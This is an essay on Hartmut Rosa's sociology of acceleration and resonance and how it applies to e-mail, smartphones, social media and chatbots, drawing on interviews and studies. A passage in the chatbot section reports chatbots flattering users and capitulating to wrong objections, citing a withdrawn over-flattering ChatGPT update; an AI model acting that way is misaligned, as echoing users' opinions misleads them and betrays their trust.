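# Hartmut Rosa on digital technology, ChatGPT and artificial intelligence

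## Who Hartmut Rosa is and the theory behind his remarks on technology

Hartmut Rosa (born 1965) is a German sociologist. He holds the chair of general and theoretical sociology at the University of Jena and has directed the Max-Weber-Kolleg, a research institute at the University of Erfurt, since 2013. He is known for his ideas of social acceleration and resonance. Social acceleration is his term for technology, social change and the pace of life all speeding up together. Resonance is a relation in which something touches a person, the person responds, and the encounter changes them. Rosa has published on phones, digital media and self-measurement since 2006, but has said much less about artificial intelligence. His most direct answer on that subject, in a 2026 interview, rests on a distinction from his book of the same year between acting on one's own judgement and merely executing what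 rules or machines prescribe. The book continues his theory of how people relate to the world, most of which he had worked out before ChatGPT existed.

Rosa studied philosophy, German and politics because he wanted to know what drives people, as Flack recounts in *Resonanz in Hartmut Rosas Soziologie der Weltbeziehung* (2025). At the London School of Economics he came across the work of the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, and he wrote his doctorate on Taylor under Axel Honneth. Honneth led him to critical theory, the Frankfurt tradition of social criticism that treats alienation as a product of social conditions and therefore as something people can change. Rosa sets out his theory in three books: *Beschleunigung* (2005, in English *Social Acceleration*) on time, *Resonanz* (2016) on the good life, and *Unverfügbarkeit* (2018, in English *The Uncontrollability of the World*) on the limits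 of control. He sees one question behind all of them, which is whether the world is silent and hostile or responds. He told Cosenza and Gifuni (2026), in *Tuning Back to the World*, that he had already asked it in an unpublished novel of some 200 pages about a school rock band.

Rosa is a public figure in Germany as well as a professor. He writes for *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*, has taken sides in print on the pandemic and on arms for Ukraine, and has published a short sociology of heavy metal. The University of Copenhagen's lecture notice *Agency and the Atrophy of Discretion in Everyday Life, Science and Politics* lists four prizes, most recently the 2023 Leibniz Prize, Germany's leading research award. His newest book, *Situation und Konstellation* (2026), is about how people have less and less room to use their own judgement. It had been a bestseller for months when Gergolet (2026) interviewed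 him for the *Corriere della Sera* in *Lo spazio di manovra si è eroso*.

Some sociologists object that Rosa blurs description and evaluation, and Flack recommends reading him as a social philosopher whose claims need not all meet the standards of an empirical study. Rosa sees his method similarly. He told Visentin (2021), in *Social theory for an open future*, that no single set of data could yield a theory of something like acceleration. Following Taylor, he tries to give the "best account" of a society from statistics, philosophy and experience, then presents it to students, teachers, homeless people or activists and revises it. He calls the result a "dialogical offer" and says it is not knowledge.

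### Acceleration, and why a modern society cannot stand still

Rosa defines acceleration as "an increase in quantity per unit of time", which includes growth as well as speed. In *Toward a resonant society*, a 2023 interview, Cassegård, Malmqvist and Ståhl describe the three processes he distinguishes. Technical acceleration is the rising speed of production, transport and communication. The acceleration of social change means that working life, families and other institutions change more often, so people can rely on their expectations for less time. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people do and experience more in a given hour and feel pressed for time.

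Suppose an adult decides to learn a short Bach prelude on the piano. (Rosa likes musical illustrations, though this one is not his.) Forty years ago she would have ordered the score and waited for it. Now she downloads it in seconds, along with a dozen recordings and a video lesson. But her firm has reorganised twice, and she no longer has the free evenings she had counted on. So she practises for twenty minutes between a video call and supper, checking the time as she plays.

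Rosa argues that these processes drive one another. New technology changes how people work and deal with each other. Once everyone has e-mail, for example, a reply that takes a week looks rude. As circumstances keep changing, people have to keep adapting or fall behind, so they pack more into the day. This leaves them short of time, so they want faster tools, and the cycle starts again. In *Eigentlich sind wir immer auf dem Weg zum Flugzeug* (2024), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, he described his own profession, academia, this way, with more e-mail, more video conferences, and to-do lists that explode for both students and professors.

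Outside forces also drive the circle. Firms profit from saving time. People in modern culture expect a richer life if they fit more experiences into it, and so they fear missing out. A society of specialised institutions generates more possibilities than anyone can handle at once, so it has to put them in sequence and hurry through them. Cassegård and his co-interviewers summarise the outcome as a "frenetic standstill", in which everything keeps changing but not in any essential way.

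Rosa uses the concept of dynamic stabilisation to explain why modern societies cannot simply slow down. In his 2025 lecture slides, *Resonance as a Source of Resilience for Adolescents and Adults*, he calls a society modern when it needs material growth, technological acceleration and cultural innovation merely to keep its institutions as they are. He mentions the health service as an example. Taxes and contributions pay for it, and both depend on the economy. If patients expect new treatments and staff expect higher wages, the service has to cut something in a year without growth.

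Rosa attributes this only partly to capitalism. He told Forschung & Lehre that every culture has a stock of knowledge and passes it on, but that modern research promises to keep extending what is known, and this promise has a logic of its own. He also does not think the process is inevitable. In the interview with Visentin in October 2020, he argued that traffic on land, at sea and in the air had grown for some 250 years, through wars and recessions, until governments stopped much of it within weeks. He insisted that political action had done this, not the virus. The example proves rather less than he wanted, because a halt of a few months under emergency rules does not show that a society can do without growth. By that autumn, he conceded that most people were trying to get things running as before.

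### Alienation and resonance

Rosa told Cosenza and Gifuni that acceleration becomes a problem when it produces alienation, so he does not object to speed itself. In his short essay *The Idea of Resonance as a Sociological Concept* (Global Dialogue, 2018), he defines alienation as relating to things, to people and to oneself without any meaningful inner connection. The other side may be hostile, or it may just leave one cold. He borrows the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's phrase for this, a "relation of relationlessness". An alienated pianist may still play her prelude without a wrong note, but it means nothing to her. Rosa's own example is a researcher who writes a paper, then a referee's report, then comments on a thesis, and feels something inside turning to stone.

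Resonance is his name for the opposite, and he gives it four features.

While practicing, the pianist is surprised by a change in the harmony and finds it moving without having decided to. This is an example of being touched. Rosa stresses that whatever touches a person must not dominate them.

She then answers by slowing down before the turn and trying a different weight in the left hand, and she hears that it makes a difference. Rosa calls this self-efficacy, the experience of reaching the other side without controlling it. People often answer physically too, with a shiver, a quicker pulse or a change in the way they sit.

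After some weeks she hears other pieces differently, and the prelude is no longer quite the piece she began with. In Rosa's account, both sides change, even when one is a picture, a landscape or a melody. The notes on the page are the same, but Rosa says in *Die ethische Haltung bedeutet für mich hören und antworten* (Gregor, 2018) that the relation comes first, and that what counts as subject and as world emerges from it. Readers who do not share that view can still accept that the piece has changed as she encounters it.

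The last feature is uncontrollability. She cannot schedule any of this for Thursday at eight, and she cannot know beforehand what it will do to her. Rosa's list varies slightly. Uncontrollability is the fourth element in his 2018 and 2020 interviews and in the definition that Flack quotes, but in the 2026 interview with Cosenza and Gifuni he names "transgression" as the fourth and mentions uncontrollability separately.

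Rosa complains that some people misread resonance as harmony or feeling good, and others as any interaction at all, even an exchange of blows. To counter the first misreading, he told Cassegård and colleagues about his best friend since school, with whom he argues about bands, football and politics until they shout at each other. They are still in resonance because each wants to hear what the other thinks. Rosa does exclude the echo, where people hear only their own voice come back. The pianist's experience would be an echo, even if a pleasant one, if she merely used the prelude to confirm a mood she was already in.

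Rosa does not want people to resonate with everything. A surgeon who felt the patient's pain while cutting could not do the job, and Gregor reports that Rosa calls the capacity for cold, analytic distance an indispensable cultural achievement. But he thinks this distance should not govern a person's whole relation to the world.

Rosa calls lasting relations of this kind axes of resonance. The horizontal axis connects people with each other, such as the pianist and her teacher. The diagonal axis connects people with things and work, such as the keyboard, the score and the craft of fingering. The vertical axis connects people with what they experience as larger than themselves, such as nature, art, history or God. Rosa places music on the vertical axis. He said in CAMPUS's *Wie geht gutes Leben, Herr Rosa?*, an interview about *Resonanz*, that music ties him to life like an umbilical cord.

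Nobody can produce resonance, but social conditions can make it very unlikely. Rosa names fear, competition and above all time pressure. Someone hurrying to catch a plane has no time for the student at the door, a beggar or music, and in his view modern people are always in this kind of hurry. Time pressure links his two big books. It also explains why he does not think mindfulness is enough, since even an attentive person may work in an institution that leaves her no time to be affected by anything.

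### The paradox of control

*Unverfügbarkeit* is hard to translate into English. Rosa first wanted "non-engineerability". He disliked "unavailability" because it reminded him of the recorded message for disconnected phone numbers. He came to accept his translator's choice, "uncontrollability", because resonance means entering a relationship that one does not control.

*Unverfügbarkeit*, Rosa's 2018 book, starts from the modern wish to bring everything within reach, to make it visible, accessible, manageable and useful. Rosa sees a paradox in this wish, because the more completely people control a thing, the less it "speaks" to them. One chapter title calls this "the puzzling retreat of the world". A thing that does exactly what someone has arranged for it to do cannot surprise her, and so it cannot touch or change her. If software corrected every note the pianist played and adjusted the tempo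 to her taste, she would have complete control of the prelude, but it could no longer respond to her.

Rosa wants a mixture of accessibility and uncontrollability, which requires some control. The pianist needs a good deal of control over her fingers before the piece can affect her, and a sonata far beyond her ability would leave her as unmoved as one that a machine played for her. Rosa told Visentin that a small child must be able to reach its parents but must not be able to command them. He thinks love depends on this mixture too, since a person whom one could fully control would stop being someone to love.

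Even full control cannot guarantee resonance. Rosa twice went to a concert by Pink Floyd, a band he loved, in great excitement and felt nothing, although he had everything that money and planning can secure. The story illustrates the claim but does not test it, and most of his support for the paradox consists of similar cases that readers are supposed to recognise from their own lives. Whether resonance can also serve as a standard for judging a society or a technology is disputed.

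In the book's last chapter before the conclusion, which Rosa says he had not planned to write, he argues that the attempt at control itself creates something that people cannot control and have reason to fear. The uncontrollable returns "as a monster", which is a different problem from a controlled world falling silent. When physicists learned to split the atom, for example, people became helpless in a new way against bombs and reactor accidents. At home, a remote control can set a room's heat, light and sound, but when it fails, the owner cannot even close the window or open the door. A jammed computer that keeps displaying "just a moment" is another example. It is uncontrollable in a way, but it does not relate to the person using it, so it only causes frustration.

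These examples are uneven. A reactor can kill people and a dead remote control is a nuisance, but in both cases people have given up other ways of acting and now depend on a system they cannot repair. The pandemic, which Rosa called the paradigm case in 2020, fits less well, because a virus can arise without any attempt at control. His argument there is about politicians and experts who had promised control and could not deliver it. He also says that the more locks, cameras and alarms people install, the less safe they feel. He calls this an empirical finding but names no study, and people who already feel unsafe may install more such devices.

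### Where Rosa talks about technology, and where he talks about AI

Rosa has written about technology since early in his career, mostly in short pieces. His *Publikationsliste* (publication list) has 377 numbered entries up to May 2026. In May 2006, before the iPhone, he wrote a column for the German edition of *Le Monde diplomatique* called "Mein Handy nervt" ("My mobile phone is annoying"). In the title of a 2018 statement, he argued that autonomous driving is progress only if people do not use the journey to work through their to-do lists. In 2020 he wrote about the smartphone for a school newspaper.

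The academic articles are more substantial. They cover resonance in the age of digitalisation (2017), digital self-tracking among German adults (2021, a statistical study with colleagues), social media and democracy (2022), and self-optimisation through digital measurements (2024). In 2024 he also published an article with Charlotte Nell and Diana Lindner on football referees and the video assistant. The 2026 book grew out of the seminar on football he had taught with two younger colleagues. The University of Erfurt also lists broadcasts and podcasts, from a 2015 ZDF television interview on acceleration to a 2025 podcast on the fulfilled life.

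No title in the list names ChatGPT or artificial intelligence. Rosa's views on AI are found inside the interviews and the 2026 book, though even these can omit the subject where a reader would expect it. His long conversation with Forschung & Lehre about acceleration at work appeared in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. It covers digitalisation, e-mail and online conferences but does not mention AI.

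Asked about AI's role in the May 2026 *Corriere* interview, Rosa told Gergolet that it replaces human action rather than making it easier. His example was an obituary, which AI writes for him instead of helping him write a better one. He mentioned AI only briefly to Cosenza and Gifuni, while explaining that he is looking for a new concept of agency. He asked whether humans differ from robots, and tied agency to intention, will and desire.

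The notice of the book in the University of Erfurt's *New publication* mentions forms, guidelines, algorithms and apps that map out people's decisions, which is a wider target than AI. A rule on paper can map out decisions just as a program can, so a remark by Rosa about "algorithms" is not necessarily about chatbots. A machine also wrote at least one online text in his name, a simulated essay called "On AI", which is not evidence of what he thinks.

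## Why digital tools and AI do not give people more time

Rosa accepts that machines save time. In the newspaper interview *Zeitnotstand in der Demokratiekrise* (Buttinger, 2019), he said it would be nonsense to claim that faster technology leads directly to a shortage of time. Rosa (2008) had already said in *Immer mehr verpasste Optionen* that faster cars and computers ought to make life slower, because people would need very little time for the things they really have to do. If people are still short of time, something else must be using up the time that machines save.

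### Ten letters, thirty e-mails

His clearest explanation is an example in *We have become too fast for nature*, an undated Ouishare interview. He supposes that fifty years ago he wrote ten letters a day, which took two hours. Ten e-mails take only one hour, so he would gain an hour a day if he stopped there. But twenty e-mails take two hours, which cancels the gain, and thirty take three. To write thirty in two hours, he has to spend four minutes on each instead of six. Rosa chose these numbers as an illustration and did not measure anything.

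If each message takes half as long but the number of messages triples, the total time spent on them goes up by half. Rosa's general rule is that people come under time pressure when the amount they do grows faster than the speed at which they do it.

Someone who can write twice as fast but writes three times as much spends more time writing. Why they write so much more still needs explaining.

Faster tools do not give people more time partly because people get used to what the tools allow. Once people had cars, Rosa says, they lived further from work, school and the cinema, and went further away on holiday. E-mail also replaces more than letters. Rosa imagines needing information from a colleague in the same company. If he walks over, he has to ask how she is and may hear a story about her grandfather, so he sends an e-mail. That saves him a few minutes but puts one more message in her inbox.

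New technology also multiplies the things a person could be doing. Rosa's example in 2008 was television, where watching one programme meant missing thirty others. He thought a video recorder made this worse, presumably because the recordings then had to be watched as well. In *Auf eine andere Art mit der Welt in Beziehung treten* (2017), an interview for the newsletter of the environmental research centre UFZ, he said, without giving a source, that a Central European household had about 400 objects around 1900 and has 10,000 today. He argued that people have to divide the same 24 hours among all these goods, contacts and options, which leaves less time for each.

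Rosa argues that someone who decides to write only ten e-mails a day and go home early will fall behind other people, even though the technology itself does not force anyone to keep up. In the 2008 article, he compares modern life to a downward escalator, on which people who stand still lose touch with their friends, current opinion and their jobs. He told Ouishare that the main driver is the fear of losing out to others. Firms and public institutions face a similar pressure because, in Rosa's theory, they must grow just to stay as they are, which he calls "dynamic stabilisation". An employer who buys software that saves an hour therefore has a reason to fill that hour with more work.

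But Rosa also concedes in the 2008 article that nobody strictly has to keep up, except perhaps at work. He adds a cultural motive for hurrying. People who no longer count on an afterlife want to get as much as possible out of this life, and someone who does everything twice as fast can seem to fit in two lives. Yet the possibilities grow faster than anyone can use them, so even people who hurry miss a larger share of them each year.

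Rosa often asks his lecture audiences whether they have recently thought they should slow down to avoid burning out, and he says that almost every hand goes up. But people who come to a talk on acceleration are hardly a fair sample for judging whether people in general are more rushed. A bigger problem for his argument is that, according to his own article, people now have three times as much time off work as their nineteenth-century ancestors. So over the long run, workers did get much of the time that machines saved, partly because unions and labour laws shortened the working day. Rosa's argument is therefore better read as a claim about feeling short of time than about the number of free hours.

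### Phones, cars and academic papers

Rosa's 2006 column about his annoying mobile phone also discussed the wider changes that leave people without settled habits. New Left Review's *Antidotes to Alienation* cites it on young professionals with temporary contracts, who move between rented flats without getting to know their neighbours or the baker.

In 2017 Rosa told UFZ that people who complain about their smartphones still want one because it extends their reach, putting all their friends and all the world's music in their pocket. A smartphone also makes its owner reachable by everyone else, which helps to explain why it can leave them with more to do even though it makes many errands quicker.

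A self-driving car is a slightly different case because it frees the driver's attention without necessarily shortening the journey. In 2018, Rosa therefore made his approval depend on how people spend the journey. Someone who now drives for forty minutes a day could look out of the window or talk to a passenger instead. But if her employer comes to expect her to answer e-mails on the way, the journey becomes part of her working day.

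Rosa thinks that in academic work, the extra output has already used up the time saved. He told Forschung & Lehre in March 2024 that scholars write more and more in less and less time, while having to deal with more and more that others have written. They lack the time to write well, and nobody can take it all in. Peer review, in which scholars assess each other's papers before publication, adds to their work. He said almost everyone he knew found this dysfunctional.

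He also thinks the pressure makes research worse. People stressed by competition and lack of time fall back on what they know, he said, so researchers stick to familiar solutions when they should be looking more widely. He attributed this to social psychology in general and named no study. When the interviewer asked whether academic work had become harder, he agreed only "intuitively" and cautioned that people are quick to take any change for a decline without checking. He even thought the chances of finding a secure job in academia had improved.

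The argument would apply to a chatbot. If a researcher can use one to draft a paper in an afternoon, she can submit more papers, but somebody still has to read and review them. Unless reading speeds up as much as writing, the queue gets longer. Rosa calls this kind of mismatch "desynchronisation", in which a fast process puts pressure on a slower one. In 2017 he gave the example of finance, where algorithms move capital in fractions of a second while people cannot speed up production and consumption at will.

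But extending his argument from e-mail to chatbots is an inference from his theory. His own examples are e-mail, cars, phones and video recorders, and his brief remarks on AI in 2026 are about whether machines act in people's place, not about saved time.

### Living by the numbers

Some items on a modern to-do list come from people's efforts to improve themselves. Rosa told Ouishare that people go to the gym and practise mindfulness because they feel they should do more for their health and their minds. He calls one form of this "parametric optimisation", which means steering one's life by measurable values such as body weight, steps, hours of sleep, calories, or friends and likes on social media. Digital devices make this much easier, because a phone can count steps all day without effort from its owner.

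Step counting relates to Rosa's argument about time because the count can always be higher. A walk is over when the walker gets home, but the walker can still compare the step count with yesterday's and with other people's. Rosa also thinks that people avoid whatever they cannot optimise. For example, they go jogging instead of playing football, because football depends on other players being free.

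In a chapter on parametric optimisation in his 2026 book *Situation und Konstellation*, he discusses how measured values shift what people notice and want. Suppose the pianist from the earlier example installs an app that records how many minutes she practises and how many wrong notes she plays. (The app is not Rosa's example.) Her figures look best when she repeats passages she already knows, and they get worse when she works slowly on the difficult change of harmony. After a month she may be more upset by a missed day than by a dull phrase, because she now wants to keep up her record as well as play the prelude well.

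This can happen without any technology, for example when a student studies only for the exam. Rosa wrote about rankings in science as early as 2008, in an article whose title calls them a symptom of "hurry sickness". Measuring also helps some people. A patient with diabetes has good reason to let her blood sugar readings guide her, and they need not take over the rest of her life. So the worry depends on whether the measure still serves the person's original purpose.

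Rosa has worked on the subject with other researchers, including Vera King and Benigna Gerisch, with whom he co-edited the 2018 volume *Lost in Perfection*. In 2021, the three and four other colleagues published a statistical study of young and middle-aged adults in Germany in *New Media & Society*, covering the personal characteristics and motives of those who track themselves digitally. Rosa and eight co-authors published a second article, on the psychological effects of digital measurement and comparison, in *Historical Social Research* in 2024.

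The two articles address different parts of the problem. Knowing who tracks themselves and why does not show whether tracking changes what people want, because those who already want to improve themselves may be the ones who buy trackers. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from before they started tracking themselves, or assign trackers at random.

### Wajcman's objection

In *Pressed for Time* (2015), the sociologist Judy Wajcman argues that devices do not speed up life by themselves. She attributes the pressure to how people design, organise and use technology, and holds that it falls very unevenly. A couple with two jobs and small children may be short of time while a retired neighbour with the same phone is not. When people have to answer e-mail within the hour, the demand comes from a manager or an office habit that nobody has questioned.

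Rosa can accept much of this. He told Buttinger that something other than technology must cause the shortage of time, and he named the compulsion to grow. He contributed a chapter to *The Sociology of Speed*, the 2017 volume that Wajcman edited with Nigel Dodd. His remedies are political too. In the UFZ interview he called for economic democracy, public ownership of financial markets, an unconditional basic income and a global inheritance tax, and did not propose restricting any device. He said simply slowing down was no solution, since a slow emergency doctor is deadly and a slow internet connection is a nuisance. He told the historian Zaretsky that he had never liked being called the "Guru of Deceleration".

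Rosa explains time pressure by something that all modern societies share, whereas Wajcman asks who is under pressure and who does the work. Her approach shows differences between people that his leaves out. Rosa told UFZ, for instance, that before the modern age people came home from the fields in the evening and had nothing more to do. That can hardly have been true of the women who cooked, mended clothes and looked after the children. But Rosa's account does explain why better rules in one office will not help much if its competitors promise customers a faster reply.

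If Wajcman is right, a workplace or a government can let people keep the time a new tool saves, for example by shortening working hours or limiting e-mail after work. Rosa would not rule this out, but he would expect competition to weaken such arrangements unless the economy changed. The long fall in working hours since the nineteenth century is some evidence for Wajcman's view, because it happened in economies that were growing and competing throughout.

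### Saved time and new tasks in Denmark

Chatbots offer a new test because millions of people began using them at work within a couple of years. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied their effects in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Their surveys in late 2023 and 2024 covered about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations that seemed especially exposed to the technology, including teachers, journalists, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours so they did not have to rely only on what workers reported.

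Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly an hour in a full-time week. Most spent that time on other work, and few took more breaks. In the official records, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in hours or earnings in any of the occupations, and they could rule out average effects of more than 1%. So chatbots had saved time on particular tasks without shortening the working week, much as one would expect from Rosa's argument.

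About 8% of workers said that chatbots had created extra work for them, including some who did not use a chatbot themselves. Some workers spent time checking what the chatbot had written, while teachers had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. Rosa's escalator fits the teachers' case well, because even a teacher who avoids the technology has to respond to the changes it causes.

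The study gives less support to the rest of Rosa's argument. It found new tasks for only one worker in twelve, which falls far short of showing that workloads grow faster than the tools speed them up. The unchanged working hours do not show whether anyone felt more rushed, or that competition used up the saved time. An hour saved each week is easily lost, and an employee on a fixed contract usually cannot go home early when she finishes a report. Wajcman could cite the same contract as an example of how the organisation of work determines who benefits.

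The saving was also small, and AI systems have become far more capable since the workers answered. By the arithmetic of the e-mail example, a workload has to grow by only about 3% to cancel a 3% saving. If a tool halved the time every task took, the number of tasks would have to double to cancel the saving.

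## Whether social media and chatbots can give a real answer

Rosa describes other obstacles to resonance besides time pressure. Someone can spend a free evening exchanging messages and still feel that nobody has answered her. Rosa explains this by the difference between an answer and an echo, which he set out in *Resonanz* (2016), six years before ChatGPT came out.

### Echo and answer

Unlike an echo, an answer comes from someone or something with its own voice. Krings and Hausstein (2022), in *Mensch – Technik – Welt*, quote the reviewer Helmut König, who summed up Rosa's theory by saying that resonance can arise only where the other side stays independent.

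An independent partner can also disagree, like Rosa's old school friend. Rosa told Gregor that an answer is more than a passive reaction. A doorbell reacts when someone presses it, but only the person who comes to the door can answer.

Suppose the pianist posts a recording of her prelude. Thirty people like it, and her old teacher comments that she hurries through the change of harmony. The likes may please her more, but she learns something new from the comment, and it may change how she plays. By Rosa's criterion the comment is an answer, even though it reaches her on the same screen as the likes. The platform also recommends more Bach because she has watched several Bach videos, so its suggestions reflect the taste she already has.

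Rosa applied the subject to politics in "Social Media Filters and Resonances" (*Theory, Culture & Society*, 2022). He starts from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on the public sphere, where citizens form their opinions in debate. In an abstract published by the University of Erfurt, Rosa asks what kind of public sphere a democracy requires, what is wrong with the present one and how to restore it. He thinks the causes of its problems are "by no means limited to social media communication". The changes he discusses concern participation, representation and spaces where people meet, so better recommendation software would hardly be enough for him.

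His caution fits a large experiment on Facebook. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues found that about half of what a typical American user saw came from like-minded sources. For three months around the 2020 election, they cut such content by about a third for some of their 23,000 participants. Those users saw more content from the other side, but their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not measurably change. Rosa could reply that scrolling past an opponent's post is different from listening to an opponent.

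### Why a screen can leave people unanswered

In *Resonanz*, Rosa objects to screens partly on physical grounds. In a passage that Krings and Hausstein quote, he writes that the world on a screen always answers through the same channel, with the same movements of eye and thumb. People can work, play and talk to friends there, but nothing has smell, taste or weight. He asks what happens to people when screens become the main medium for almost all their relations to the world.

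He returned to the subject in 2017 with the article "Resonanzen im Zeitalter der Digitalisierung" ("Resonances in the age of digitalisation"), and in 2020 with the essay for a school newspaper in Bruchsal. Rosa titled the essay "My friends think I'm dead!" and subtitled it "The smartphone as resonator, or: something is wrong here". A teenager might say this after a day without her phone, if her friends are so used to constant contact that silence alarms them. A quick sign of life is enough to stop them worrying, but it is a very limited kind of answer.

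By 2026, Rosa put more emphasis on whether a person is inside a situation or apart from it. He told Cosenza and Gifuni, in the interview for a Naples journal, that people at a concert are inside a situation, with its sounds and smells and the bodies around them. People at a screen stand apart from the world, which comes to them as a text, a game, the news or even an interview. He said this contributes to a feeling of being cut off, and that resonance between people requires "co-presence and full engagement". He also said he did not think that screens are bad in themselves or that all digital interaction is harmful.

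Taken literally, the demand for co-presence is too strict, because it would rule out letters and long phone calls between old friends. A narrow channel cannot be what prevents resonance either. People also read novels with one repeated movement of the eyes, yet in 2020 Rosa published an essay on the "wonder of narrative resonance" for a book about why people read. In 2014 he wrote in *Die Zeit* that a recording, a new Pink Floyd album, lets listeners hear their own biography afresh.

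His question about screens as the main medium for nearly everything is harder to dismiss. A novel is one thing among many in a reader's day, but she may use her phone for work, friends, music and news, and may handle all of them in the same hurried way.

Typed messages can also help people who would otherwise say nothing. Stroh et al. (2022), in *Chatten gegen die Entfremdung*, note that young people avoid phone calls and sometimes find them unpleasant, although a call conveys more of the other person than a typed message. Rosa says that frightened people close themselves off. If typing makes a shy person less afraid, it may make an answer more likely. This would support Krings and Hausstein's view that digital technology can both enable and prevent resonance.

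### A chatbot and the four features of resonance

Rosa did not assess chatbots as conversation partners in the Naples interview. His obituary example is about AI taking over a task, not about talking to AI.

Still, Rosa's remarks in Naples about agency are relevant here. If an agent needs a will or a desire, and a chatbot has neither, then a chatbot is not an agent and cannot really answer. But he also said that a conversation, like a dance or a football match, seems to develop a character of its own that belongs to neither participant. He calls the place where this happens the "interspace", a word he borrows from Charles Taylor. A long exchange with a chatbot can also take a turn that the user did not plan, so a chatbot may not need a will to give a real answer.

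One can apply Rosa's four features to a chatbot, but the conclusions are inferences from his theory, not his own judgments. Suppose the pianist asks a chatbot why the change of harmony moves her, and it replies that the bass holds its note while the chords above move away from it, so she hears the distance grow.

This may well touch her. Nothing in Rosa's definition requires that whatever touches a person should have feelings, since a melody has none.

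Self-efficacy is more doubtful. A chatbot replies to everything she writes, at any hour, which may feel like more influence than she has over most people. But Rosa uses the term to mean reaching the other side without controlling it. If she objects that the bass does move, and the chatbot apologises and agrees even though it was right, she has only heard her own opinion repeated. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Chatbots often give in like this, but not always. One that told her she had misread the bass clef, and did not back down when she protested, would come closer to giving her a real answer.

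Whether the exchange has the third feature, transformation, depends on what one compares the chatbot with. The pianist may hear the prelude differently afterward. The chatbot uses what she has written for the rest of the conversation, and for longer if it stores notes about her, but ordinary use does not retrain the underlying model as she types. A friend who had talked with her all evening would also be changed. But Rosa counts music as a partner in resonance even though the notes stay the same, so a chatbot can meet his standard for music without meeting his standard for a friend.

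As for uncontrollability, the pianist cannot predict exactly what the chatbot will write, because the software chooses its words partly at random. But dice are also unpredictable, and people don't regard them as partners. She also cannot make herself feel moved by the chatbot, just as she cannot at the piano. But she can have the reply rewritten until she likes it, ask for a kinder tone or delete the exchange. She has less control over her teacher, who can be bored, refuse to continue or cancel the lesson.

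A chatbot does about as well on these tests as a book or a piece of music, but worse than a person. Rosa expects a lot of music, so matching it is significant. This becomes a problem when someone takes the chatbot for a friend, because it then has to meet the more demanding standard for a person.

### Labourdette's fourth axis

The French filmmaker and educator Benoît Labourdette thinks people can have resonant experiences with AI that Rosa's theory has no place for. In *Displaced Resonance* (2026), he argues that a chatbot fits none of Rosa's three axes because it is not another person, it takes part in a dialogue, unlike clay or a violin, and it does not exceed people as nature does. He therefore adds a fourth, the "entangled axis", named after the physicists' term for particles that remain linked at a distance.

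He calls this resonance "displaced" because he thinks people resonate through the machine with the human beings whose writing went into it. When a reply moves him, he hears a collective voice that no single person has ever had. He concedes that the relation is lopsided, since the machine has no body, no world and nothing at stake. But he considers it less lopsided than it looks, because the machine adapts during a conversation, keeps track of longer projects and may later learn from users who allow it.

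Labourdette also draws on workshops he has led with people suffering from addictions and with adolescents in serious difficulty. He reports that for some of them, talking to a machine that neither judges nor tires was a real support. A shy or stigmatised person may find her question taken seriously for the first time. In the same article, he warns against companies that sell virtual partners who never say no, and he warns that some users lose touch with reality and withdraw from other people. He judges these conversations by whether they enrich a person's other relations or replace them.

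That test is useful even for readers who see no need for a new axis, but the axis itself is harder to defend. A library also puts readers in touch with people who are dead or far away, and Rosa's scheme already has room for books and history. Labourdette replies that an archive returns a text as it was, while a chatbot composes something new for the person who asks. But adapting to the user also makes an echo more convincing. Labourdette says he is touched when a reply puts into words exactly what he was looking for without knowing it. He cannot tell from that feeling whether he has discovered something or is reading his own half-formed opinion in better prose.

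### Rallies and flattering machines

The same difficulty affects Rosa's theory as a whole. People at a political rally can be deeply moved, chant and hear the speaker respond, and go home changed, and no organiser could have guaranteed the mood. If this is resonance, resonance is not a reliable standard for a good life or a good society. Wils's *Resonanz als Schlüssel zur Gegenwart?* introduces a 2019 volume of essays on Rosa in which Hilge Landweer discusses "good" and "bad" resonances. Rosa wrote a reply for that volume and published another reply to critics, "Beethoven, the Sailor, the Boy and the Nazi", in 2020.

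Rosa already had an argument against this objection in *Resonanz*. Erulo (2025), in *Resonanz und Emanzipation*, quotes him as saying that a relation to the world without interruptions or encounters with the strange would be flat and "potentially totalitarian". It would also end in silence, because the world would lose its own voice. On this view, a crowd that shouts down every dissenter is experiencing an echo rather than resonance, however strongly it feels otherwise. In a 2017 reply to critics, which Erulo also quotes, Rosa places "the cry of the unreconciled" at the root of resonance, so resonance cannot mean that everyone agrees.

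In the Naples interview, Rosa added that people must be able to consent to the way an encounter changes them, and that democracy needs citizens who listen even to those whose positions they reject. He also described resonance as both an experience that someone has and a relation that others can examine. A person at a rally has the experience, but the relation may lack a second voice.

This preserves the concept but makes it harder to use. If feeling moved is not enough, someone else has to judge whether a person's experience was resonance, and critics suspect that such judgments are paternalistic. *Hartmut Rosa’s Critical Theory of Resonance versus Acceleration* defends Rosa against this charge and the charge of totalitarianism. Erulo raises a different worry, taken from the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought that a society based on domination distorts even how people experience things.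 Rosa holds that some good experiences under capitalism are genuine and can be a starting point for change. He needs this claim, because without it nobody could know what resonance is like, but it gives people no way to tell which experiences are genuine.

Outsiders can check for a second voice more easily with a chatbot than at a rally. They can ask it the same question twice, once as a supporter of some opinion and once as an opponent. If it agrees with both, it is echoing each of them. This test does not require overruling what users felt.

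### What a trial of chatbots found about loneliness

Rosa also told Cosenza and Gifuni that loneliness is a symptom of lost resonance and that digitalisation strongly supports the sense of isolation, though he cited no study. Krings and Hausstein note that he largely leaves open how to measure resonance. Researchers can measure loneliness, however, and some have done so in chatbot users.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 981 people. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. The researchers asked participants about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence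 on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

The assigned versions made little difference. Whichever version they had, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and to see less of other people. Rosa would expect this, and Labourdette fears it when the machine replaces other relations.

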